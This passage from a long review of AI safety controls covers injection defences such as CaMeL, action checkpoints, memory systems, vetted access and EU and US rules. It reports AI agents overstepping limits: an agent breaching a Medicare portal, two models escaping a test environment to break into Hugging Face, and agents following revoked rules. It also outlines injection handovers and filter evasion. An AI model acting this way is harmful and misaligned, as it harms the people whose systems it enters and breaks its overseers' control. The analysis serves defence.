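Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each of them. Suppose one agent reads the user's mail and asks a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. If the first agent includes the summary in its written request, the second treats the whole request as coming from its user, including any hidden instructions copied from the mail.

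In their tests, running CaMeL on each agent cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every remaining success happened at a handover of this kind. The researchers stopped those too by making agents pass instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the fixed set of attacks was too easy for at least one model.

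Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planning model writes out every contingency in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Agents using this design kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on a standard benchmark.

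An attacker can't add a new action to such a plan but can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues got an agent to click on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, which took it to a malicious site. The plan already allowed the agent to click on a cookie notice. Labels and rules help less here than they do for email, because "click at this point" could close a window or delete a file.

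Narisetty and colleagues warn that most published results for designs like CaMeL come from fixed attacks, the same kind of test that once made filters look strong. A fixed program is harder to attack than a filter because persuading the model isn't enough. But CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways to leak information. For instance, an attacker may be able to infer something private from whether an action happened.

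### A single checkpoint for all actions

McCann wants a system to act on the world through a single route. In his design, the computing part can't send a message or change a database itself. It can only produce a structured request that names the action. A checkpoint then verifies that the requester is trusted and has the necessary permission, and either performs the action or refuses it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the checkpoint examines a request in a fixed format and doesn't need to predict what a program will do.

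His example shows why a partial check is not enough. A filter inspects an agent's outgoing email for sensitive information, but the agent can also query a database and browse the web. It can still leak private data by putting it in a web address and opening that address. With a single checkpoint, the web request has to pass inspection too.

Inspection alone doesn't stop the leak, however. If the agent has permission to browse, a request to open a web address may look proper. To block it, the checkpoint would also need a record that the address contains private data, which CaMeL's labels provide. McCann acknowledges that his design controls whether a component can act at all, whereas systems that track information control which data can reach whom.

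McCann argues that small gaps in coverage add up, just as repeated jailbreak attempts do. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways a system can act, there is about a 63% chance that it misses at least one of 100 independent actions. This is a fair warning for agents that take thousands of steps, but most of the missed actions would be harmless, so the chance of an incident is lower than 63% unless an attacker is looking for the gap.

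He also maintains that developers can't add this kind of control to a finished system and must build it in from the start. Narisetty and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing out that Progent can be placed between an existing agent and its tools without any change to the agent. Both positions are reasonable because an added checkpoint can control every action that passes through it, but only the design of the whole system can ensure that no action bypasses it.

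Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a related idea in a simulated town whose AI agents could steal, fight and set fires. In 18 runs, a checkpoint with a strict rule refused 341 attempted crimes before they took effect, and no crime succeeded. Punishing agents afterwards had no visible effect on the ones punished. In another experiment, one organisation ran the checkpoint dishonestly and let through 71 crimes by its own agents. The researchers gave the agents no means of attacking the checkpoint, so the result is weak evidence of how it would withstand a skilled attacker.

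McCann concedes that a checkpoint will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If the email assistant's list of approved addresses includes a mailing list that strangers can join, the checkpoint will always let the assistant send the files to that list.

### Outdated rules in an agent's memory

Limits on what an agent can read can also prevent harmful actions. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) compared such a limit with a filter on the agent's decisions. They studied memory systems, which store facts for an agent between sessions. Some mark an outdated fact, such as an old rule, as revoked but keep it so that people can check it later.

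The researchers stored an old rule and its replacement together. In one scenario, the old rule allowed the company to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbade it. They asked the agent an ordinary question and recorded whether it took the action that only the old rule allowed. They tested nine language models on nine scenarios, running each combination ten times.

Two of the set-ups they tested returned the revoked rule, and both ranked it above the current one every time. One returns revoked rules by default. The other normally hides them, but the researchers had switched that protection off. Across these two set-ups, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered this to 37.2%. A filter on the chosen action lowered it to 18.1%, but the researchers had given the filter the text of the revoked rules, which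 a real one might not have. When the memory system withheld revoked records, agents took no unsafe actions.

The zero is unsurprising because an agent that never sees the old rule has no reason to follow it. In the other cases, the agent received the text of both rules but not the mark showing which one was revoked, so it had to guess. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and stronger models did not guess consistently better.

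Withholding revoked records works only if they are marked correctly. When the researchers supplied the rules as ordinary text and relied on each system to detect the contradiction, one system marked the old rule in four of the nine scenarios, another in six and the other three in none. Shen and colleagues built a guard that also checks for contradictions itself. It prevented every unsafe action on one system, but on two others the agents did slightly worse than with no guard.

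When a memory system gave no dates, an early version of the guard used the order of the search results to determine which rule was older. The restriction itself worked, but the guard withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%.

### When the text itself is the harm

Limits on actions can't prevent harm that comes from reading an answer. A chatbot with no tools can still explain how to make a poison. Even if the email assistant isn't allowed to send anything, hidden instructions could make it report in its summary that a supplier has new bank details, and the user would then send the money to the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly left such cases out of its goals. McCann accepts that filters and trained refusals are still needed for what models write.

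Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is an architectural control that does affect the text a model produces. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, the source of the tenfold improvement in resistance mentioned earlier. They removed documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of the missing material. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

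This is much stronger protection than a trained refusal. But a model can still use dangerous information it finds in its prompt, so a search tool could undo part of the benefit. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge from related subjects. A company that removes too much can't correct the mistake as easily as it can adjust a filter's threshold, and it can't restore the knowledge for a vetted virologist just by changing an account setting.

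Hacking skill is probably harder to remove than facts about pathogens because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

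The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its 57.5-point gain over the previous Kimi model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), so anyone can now try to teach the model the missing material. An attacker who downloads it gets a somewhat weaker hacking tool than Moonshot could have released, but a far better one than the previous model.

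## Controlling who may use powerful models

A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about growing a pathogen. Anthropic points out that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the organism it protects against. Similarly, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make human blood pressure crash. A filter that reads only the question has to treat the researcher and the terrorist alike. Removing the knowledge from the model doesn't help, because the researcher loses it too. Only facts about the person asking, such as their employer and their laboratory's work, can distinguish the two.

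Suppose 10,000 people want the same dual-use help and 100 of them mean harm. If they all word the request identically, a filter can only allow every request or block every request. If the company checks applicants first, and 80% of the honest ones but only 5% of the attackers pass, it can help 7,920 honest people while letting five attackers through. These percentages are made up, and the 5% matters most because attackers have a strong reason to apply and will try to look like honest applicants.

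People who pass vetting usually get the same model with looser filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable and only vetted users can use Mythos. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The average user therefore loses very little by using Fable, but a virologist whose whole job is in a restricted subject may lose a lot.

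### What applicants have to prove

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work. All of them include the Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
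| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must have a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team must prove it has an established security programme, using evidence such as a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also show the team's skill, for instance through professional certifications or published research. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

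The security engineer from the earlier examples could apply for Defense Access to confirm that a flaw in her server is real. Her employer would have to qualify for Red Team Access before she could develop new exploits. If her employer relies on outside testers, the testing firm has to apply instead, and then needs separate approval to work for clients.

Vetting users does not prove that they have permission to attack a particular server. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI requires users to stay within systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Both requirements still rely on the user's word, as chatbots did when hackers claimed to have permission, but an identified company has more to lose by lying than someone using an anonymous account.

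OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, began in May 2026 and gained two tiers in August, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as malware analysis, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which is for advanced security assessments. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

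In August, Anthropic promised an access route for professional biology researchers, whose work Fable's filter still blocked. It has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's equivalent is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the planned research, then lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. Approval for one subject doesn't carry over to another, so a member of Anthropic's cyber programme still gets the ordinary biology filters.

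### From chosen partners to open applications

Companies can also control access by releasing a model to a few partners first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders and makers of critical software an early Mythos model. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. After the export-control order in June, Anthropic had to withdraw the successor, Mythos 5. It later restored access, first to a set of US organisations.

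By October, individuals on a paid plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. In about six months, Anthropic had gone from picking its partners to reviewing applications submitted through a website. It moved the existing Glasswing members into the highest tier, Specialized Access, where it reviews new applicants together with the US government.

A staged release makes sense for hacking skills because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally capable tools. The benefit is smaller for biology because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than patching a program, which a company can do in days. Even in cybersecurity, the head start helps only if the early users include the people who maintain vulnerable software or report what they find to those people.

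OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 and now stages access by model as well as by user. Members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and some GPT-6 models. They usually get the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval, and they need Red itself for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue members looser access on Astra. Each new model therefore seems to start with a smaller trusted group that grows over time.

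### Conditions after approval

Approved users still face restrictions. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns that its filters may block some permitted work. OpenAI leaves the looser setting off until an approved user turns it on.

Both companies restrict what members can pass on. If a verified firm built a public chatbot on its looser access, unverified people could use that access too. OpenAI prohibits members from reselling Daybreak or putting it in products for customers. Anthropic can approve a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and customers see only the finished work. It also accepts applications for some defensive products, provided customers can't direct the model or read its raw output.

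Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data for monitoring, as it already does by default for users of its most capable models. Organisations that are already exempt can stay exempt for internal work. Anthropic is developing a system to run automated checks on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure. The data requirement partly makes up for the looser filters, since a company that blocks fewer requests has more need to check how users applied the answers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it finds activity that violates its policies.

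### Judging an account over time

Account monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request would. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers make a certain kind of request twice as often as other users. One such request raises the chance that an account belongs to an attacker to only about two in 10,000. If each request were independent evidence, 10 of them would raise it to about 9% and 14 to about 62%.

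Real requests are not independent, because even an honest project produces many similar questions. A professional tester's account might therefore look alarming. Verification helps because reviewers can compare the account's activity with the work described in the application.

If a company banned every account at the 9% level, it would ban about ten innocent users for each attacker. This is a good reason to try milder measures first, as OpenAI does. A banned user may also open another account or go to a different company, and the first company can then no longer see what they are doing.

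Monitoring seems to work better against long projects than short ones. A hacking campaign that takes weeks, like the Chinese state-sponsored one that Anthropic discovered, gives reviewers many chances to notice it, and they may stop it before it does the worst damage. But someone who needs a single answer about a poison may get it before anyone reviews the account, as happened with some of the ChatGPT users OpenAI banned.

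### Stolen accounts and other ways round the rules

A verified account is worth stealing, so both companies have tightened their security rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September, in addition to a government ID check. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October. The passkey has to stay on a physical device and can't be copied or synced, so a thief who learns the member's password still can't sign in. But the member could lend the device to someone else or type in that person's questions.

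Programs sign in with a secret code called an API key, which a thief can also use. For Defense Access, Anthropic allows only keys that expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting keys altogether on 15 December. The seven-day limit reduces how long a stolen key is useful, though a week is plenty of time to develop an exploit.

Access is harder to control among an organisation's employees. If a company on Anthropic's Team plan gets Defense Access, every user on its plan gets it, although Anthropic verifies only the organisation and the applicant. Red Team Access is stricter because members must belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must attest that it runs background checks.

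Verification can go wrong. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue after correcting what it called a technical issue in its process, and asked them to apply again. It apologised but did not describe the fault. The removals suggest that OpenAI no longer trusted its original approvals, so some of those people may have been admitted without a proper check.

Location rules are easier to evade than identity checks, since a user can route traffic through another country or buy access from someone there. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but the state-sponsored hackers used it anyway. People were still getting around its regional restrictions in September 2026.

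An attacker may not need to join a verification programme. The programmes check people who want looser filters, but someone who can divide a harmful project into innocent questions can use ordinary accounts. Sun and colleagues thought such attacks might require linking accounts to people. Verified access does this only for its members, and many more people never apply. It also has no effect on downloadable models, so restricting a closed model is useful only while the downloadable ones are clearly worse.

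### Delay, exclusion and privacy

Honest users can sometimes get approval quickly. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours, though one case doesn't show how long approval usually takes. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but warns that high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Two weeks is tolerable for a planned security test, but too long for someone responding to an attack. Public health researchers would face the same problem in an outbreak if they applied only after a filter had blocked them.

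The same newsletter suggests that Anthropic favours people with public work tied to an organisation, such as conference talks or published flaws. The published rules for Red Team Access are consistent with this. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone can't meet those terms. This is probably a sensible way to reject fake companies, which can easily make a website but not a record of past clients. However, a new firm may have to win its first clients without the tools its competitors use.

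Foreign applicants may be turned down for reasons they can't change. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could divert its access or compel it to share that access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, since a government could force even an honest company to share its access. But hospitals and power companies in the excluded countries run much of the same software as those elsewhere, and attackers may exploit the same flaws.

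People refused by mistake have few ways to correct the error. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days and advises them to provide stronger evidence, which is difficult if they don't know what was missing.

Applicants also give up some privacy. They have to provide identity documents and describe their security work, and the company may then keep their conversations with the model. Those conversations can include details of unfixed flaws, so anyone who stole the records could learn how to attack the members' own systems. Anthropic's plan to leave the data in customers' infrastructure would reduce this risk for large organisations, but it probably wouldn't help an independent researcher with an ordinary subscription.

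### Evidence that verification reduces misuse

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but that, combined with its other safeguards, they meaningfully reduce the risk. It gives no figures for the reduction. A count of bans among verified users would not measure the reduction, because a low count could mean either that few of them misuse the models or that OpenAI fails to notice when they do.

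A company could get better evidence by testing its own verification. It could hire people to apply with false documents or invented employers and record how many it approved. It could also have approved testers carry out a simulated harmful project and measure how long the account reviewers took to notice. The results would replace the made-up 5% in the earlier example with a measurement, at least for attackers as skilled as the testers.

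The logs that Cisco Talos collected provide some indirect support for controlling access. Many of the hackers who got help just by claiming to have permission would presumably have failed if they had needed a photo ID, a registered business and a record of professional work. But more careful criminals might have stolen an approved account or used a downloadable model instead.

Checks on identity and employment should work worst against governments, which can supply a real company with real staff and genuine certificates. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in one of those programmes might have the same credentials as a vaccine researcher. To reject that scientist, an AI company would need to know what the laboratory really does, and it may be able to learn that only from an intelligence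 agency.

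## Company duties, outside testing and law

Filters, limits on agents and checks on users work only if an AI company chooses to build them and maintains them. Some critics therefore treat safety as the whole organisation's job, and want outside testers and the law to make sure that companies do it. Their argument comes from the study of plane crashes and industrial accidents.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

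Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe whole. In Control, a magazine for industrial engineers, she points out that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". These accidents come from how the parts interact. In a hypothetical hospital, a chatbot could accurately summarise a patient's notes, a filter could correctly find nothing harmful in the summary, and a doctor could reasonably rely on it. The patient could still get the wrong drug if another department's records listed an allergy and the chatbot had no access to them.

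*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's approach to AI. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent, then identify hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst case. For each hazard, they set a limit on how people may design or run the system and make someone responsible for enforcing it. In the hospital, the hazard is a doctor prescribing from incomplete records. The limit might be that the chatbot gives no summary until it has checked every department's files.

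Enforcing a limit requires a goal, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening and an accurate understanding of the process. A filter is built with a goal and can block text, but it receives little information beyond the conversation and none about what the user does next. By this standard, it is poorly suited to preventing harm that develops later.

Dobbe cites a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Most press coverage focused on the driver, and investigators named her role as the probable cause. But they also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of drivers as contributing causes, and both problems would have remained if Uber had only replaced her.

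McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this traditional approach "downstream" safety because it assesses a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself, for instance whether it will explain how to make a bomb. A company that sells one model to hospitals, banks and schools can do the upstream work, but it can't study every setting, so each customer has to do some of the downstream work.

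In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about deliberate misuse. A phishing email looks like any other work email with an urgent deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse must mainly be outside the model, at the point where attackers use what it wrote. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

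They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law, thought their position was still too sweeping. In a reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), he argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

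The phishing example is convincing because a good defence exists at a later stage. Narayanan and Kapoor's biological weapons example is now less convincing. They argued that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute has since found that AI is making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices. Blocking such help may therefore prevent more harm now than it would have in 2024.

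### What each duty would catch

The argument for structural controls is rather vague until someone specifies who must do what. The duties mentioned most often are a named owner for each risk, tests of ordinary use, outside testers, incident reports and authority to withdraw a product. Each can catch failures that a filter cannot.

Each safeguard needs a named owner who has to act when it stops working. Koch wants every control to have an accountable owner and to produce evidence, such as a log, that someone can audit. Without an owner, people may know about a weakness that nobody has the job of fixing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the danger, but the organisation never put that knowledge together and acted on it.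 In an AI company, the equivalent might be an engineer who knows a filter's training data are out of date but assumes another team is dealing with it.

Testing ordinary use matters because many harms involve no attacker. Burt and colleagues list plausible but wrong medical or financial advice, leaks of confidential information and discrimination, any of which can occur without a banned word. Red teaming is likely to miss these harms because it concentrates on malicious users. Burt's firm sells AI risk services, but the point about discrimination is easy to check independently.

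Suppose a recruiter asks a model to assess 1,000 applicants, and it recommends half of the men but only a third of the equally qualified women. Each answer may be polite and plausible, so a filter that checks them one at a time would miss the bias, which appears only when someone compares the answers. Kroll and colleagues cite a real case, in which a US health care program used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they had been worried about bias.

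Outside testers can look for weaknesses that a company would prefer not to find. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a developer benefits from finding a fault it can fix. But if it finds that its model is useful for hacking and can't fix this, it must either hold the model back or admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool, so it is better off not looking. A filter can't correct for this, because the same company decides what the filter should detect. Outsiders have biases too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the early evidence on biological risks came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

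Incident reports cover harm that happens after a conversation ends. When a filter wrongly lets a request through, it records the text as harmless, so the first sign of a mistake may be a complaint or a police inquiry. Dobbe warns that people often don't use reporting systems. They may find the system confusing, see no follow-up, or fear that someone will use the information against them.

Someone also needs the authority to withdraw a product. A filter checks one exchange at a time, so people have to judge whether the whole product is too risky, as Google's managers did when they stopped Gemini from drawing people. That authority is of little use if commercial goals always come first. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, cites a news report that OpenAI went ahead with plans to allow adult content after its safety staff had raised concerns. He offers the case only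 as an illustration because that report is his only source.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a company can meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

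The code asks for both filters and structural controls, but it is much more specific about the organisation. A company must have safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks. Filtering requests and answers is one example of a suitable safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and opening access first to vetted users. In principle a company could do without filters if its other safeguards were good enough. The organisational duties leave less room:

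- The company must define who is responsible for each part of managing the risks. It can satisfy this by making the executives who run research or products own the risks, and having a different executive, who runs neither, monitor them.
- It must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally hold up publication for no more than 30 business days.
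- It must report a serious incident within two days of learning that its model was involved in a severe disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.
- If the risks are not acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

Requiring access to a version with few safeguards is sensible because it lets evaluators measure what an attacker would gain by getting past the filters. Samwald and colleagues also try to address the fear of blame that discourages reporting. Signatories accept that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against staff who tell the authorities about risks.

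These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

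Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. He also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge EU leaders to make sure evaluations, fines and removals from the market follow the Commission's requests. This suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those steps by late November.

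Harms like the recruiter's biased recommendations mostly fall under the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Enforcement will depend largely on national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission a point of contact. Older laws against discrimination still apply during the delay.

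### American rules

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects certain employees who report dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

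SB 53 requires a company to explain which safeguards it uses, how it makes sure that staff apply them, and how far it involved outside evaluators. It does not require the company to use filters, hire evaluators or set any particular limit on what a model can do. The law is therefore mainly an organisational control that works through disclosure. It deals only with catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so it does not cover the recruiter's biased model.

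The European and Californian rules both use a threshold for training compute to decide which models to cover. Ansari objects that a company can also make a model more capable after training, for instance by letting it work longer on each answer. A model below the threshold could then do the same work as one above it.

The federal approach is less formal. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary testing framework, under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw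 Fable 5.

In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the tests examine a model's filters, what it can do without them, or both. The government evidently considers filters important, because in the dispute over Fable 5 it acted on a reported bypass and lifted its order after Anthropic had trained a new filter.

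### What experts expected

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known survey on the subject, and dates from before any of these rules applied. It asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, mass-casualty weapons, and bias. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

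| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 51–84% |

Supporters of structural controls can point out that incident reports and outside audits had higher minimum and maximum scores than filters. But more than half of the experts backed filters for every kind of risk, and filtering was one of the eight measures Uuk and colleagues named as priorities. The ranges also overlap a lot, and the highest score for filters was above the highest for risk committees or whistleblower protection.

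The experts gave opinions on whether each measure would work, not on how much harm it would prevent. They also had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. Critics of regulation doubt these assumptions. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, so probably few had run such measures inside an AI company.

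### Late notice of two break-ins

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

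The European code would allow a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting only when the company learns that its model was involved. Earlier notice would have let the government check its systems and warn anyone affected about three months sooner, though it would not have prevented the break-in. The case is good evidence that a government can't count on prompt notice, and a filter would not have changed that.

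A legal duty may not solve the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the European code, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post". His complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI missed the five-day deadline, since the company may have published the post within that time. But it suggests that signing a code is not enough to keep a regulator informed. The Commission can now impose fines, so the next serious incident will be a better test of whether a legal duty works.

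### Governance that depends on the governed

Sawaf thinks none of the current arrangements can work for the most serious risks. He compares governing to refereeing or auditing, which require a judge who is separate from the party being judged. An AI company's internal rules don't meet this requirement because the company sets the limits, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. Sawaf argues that laws such as the AI Act have the same weakness, though less obviously, because regulators depend on what companies report.

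He then considers increasingly severe threats, from a bad answer to one user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that act without anyone's permission. The more severe the threat, the less he thinks anyone can rely on the company's cooperation. A company may have a strong interest in hiding a serious problem, or may not know that its system has gone wrong.

Ansari's ratings partly support this. Fifteen of the twenty controls he examined rely on technology already in commercial use, but he considers them ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users are not highly skilled attackers. He rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

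Sawaf's remedy is a separate layer between the AI system and its users. It would read everything that passes in either direction, apply rules set by public authorities, and answer to someone other than the company. He has not tested the idea. The layer would also have to judge texts, so in practice it would be another filter. Its independence would help if a company had weakened its own filter to please customers, but would not help it tell a security engineer from a thief who asks the same question. Attackers could also adapt to it as they do to other filters.

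His standard is also extremely strict, because a framework fails if it is inadequate against any threat on the spectrum. A rule that greatly reduced fraud but did nothing about rogue agents would fail, though it might be well worth having. He wrote in May 2026, before the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself. That power makes European regulators less dependent on companies' reports, provided they have enough people to use it. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

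### Slow rules, paper compliance and politics

Laws take longer to put in place than filters. The EU's first enforcement powers over general-purpose models came two years after the AI Act entered into force, whereas Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Slowness is a weaker objection to duties inside a company, which can appoint a risk owner or hire outside testers whenever it likes.

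A more serious worry is that companies will produce documents without making their systems safer. Koch warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance standard while its AI agent still lacks meaningful controls. Kroll and colleagues favour organisational reform, but they describe some current audits and documentation as rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. The open letter on the AI Act also objects that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

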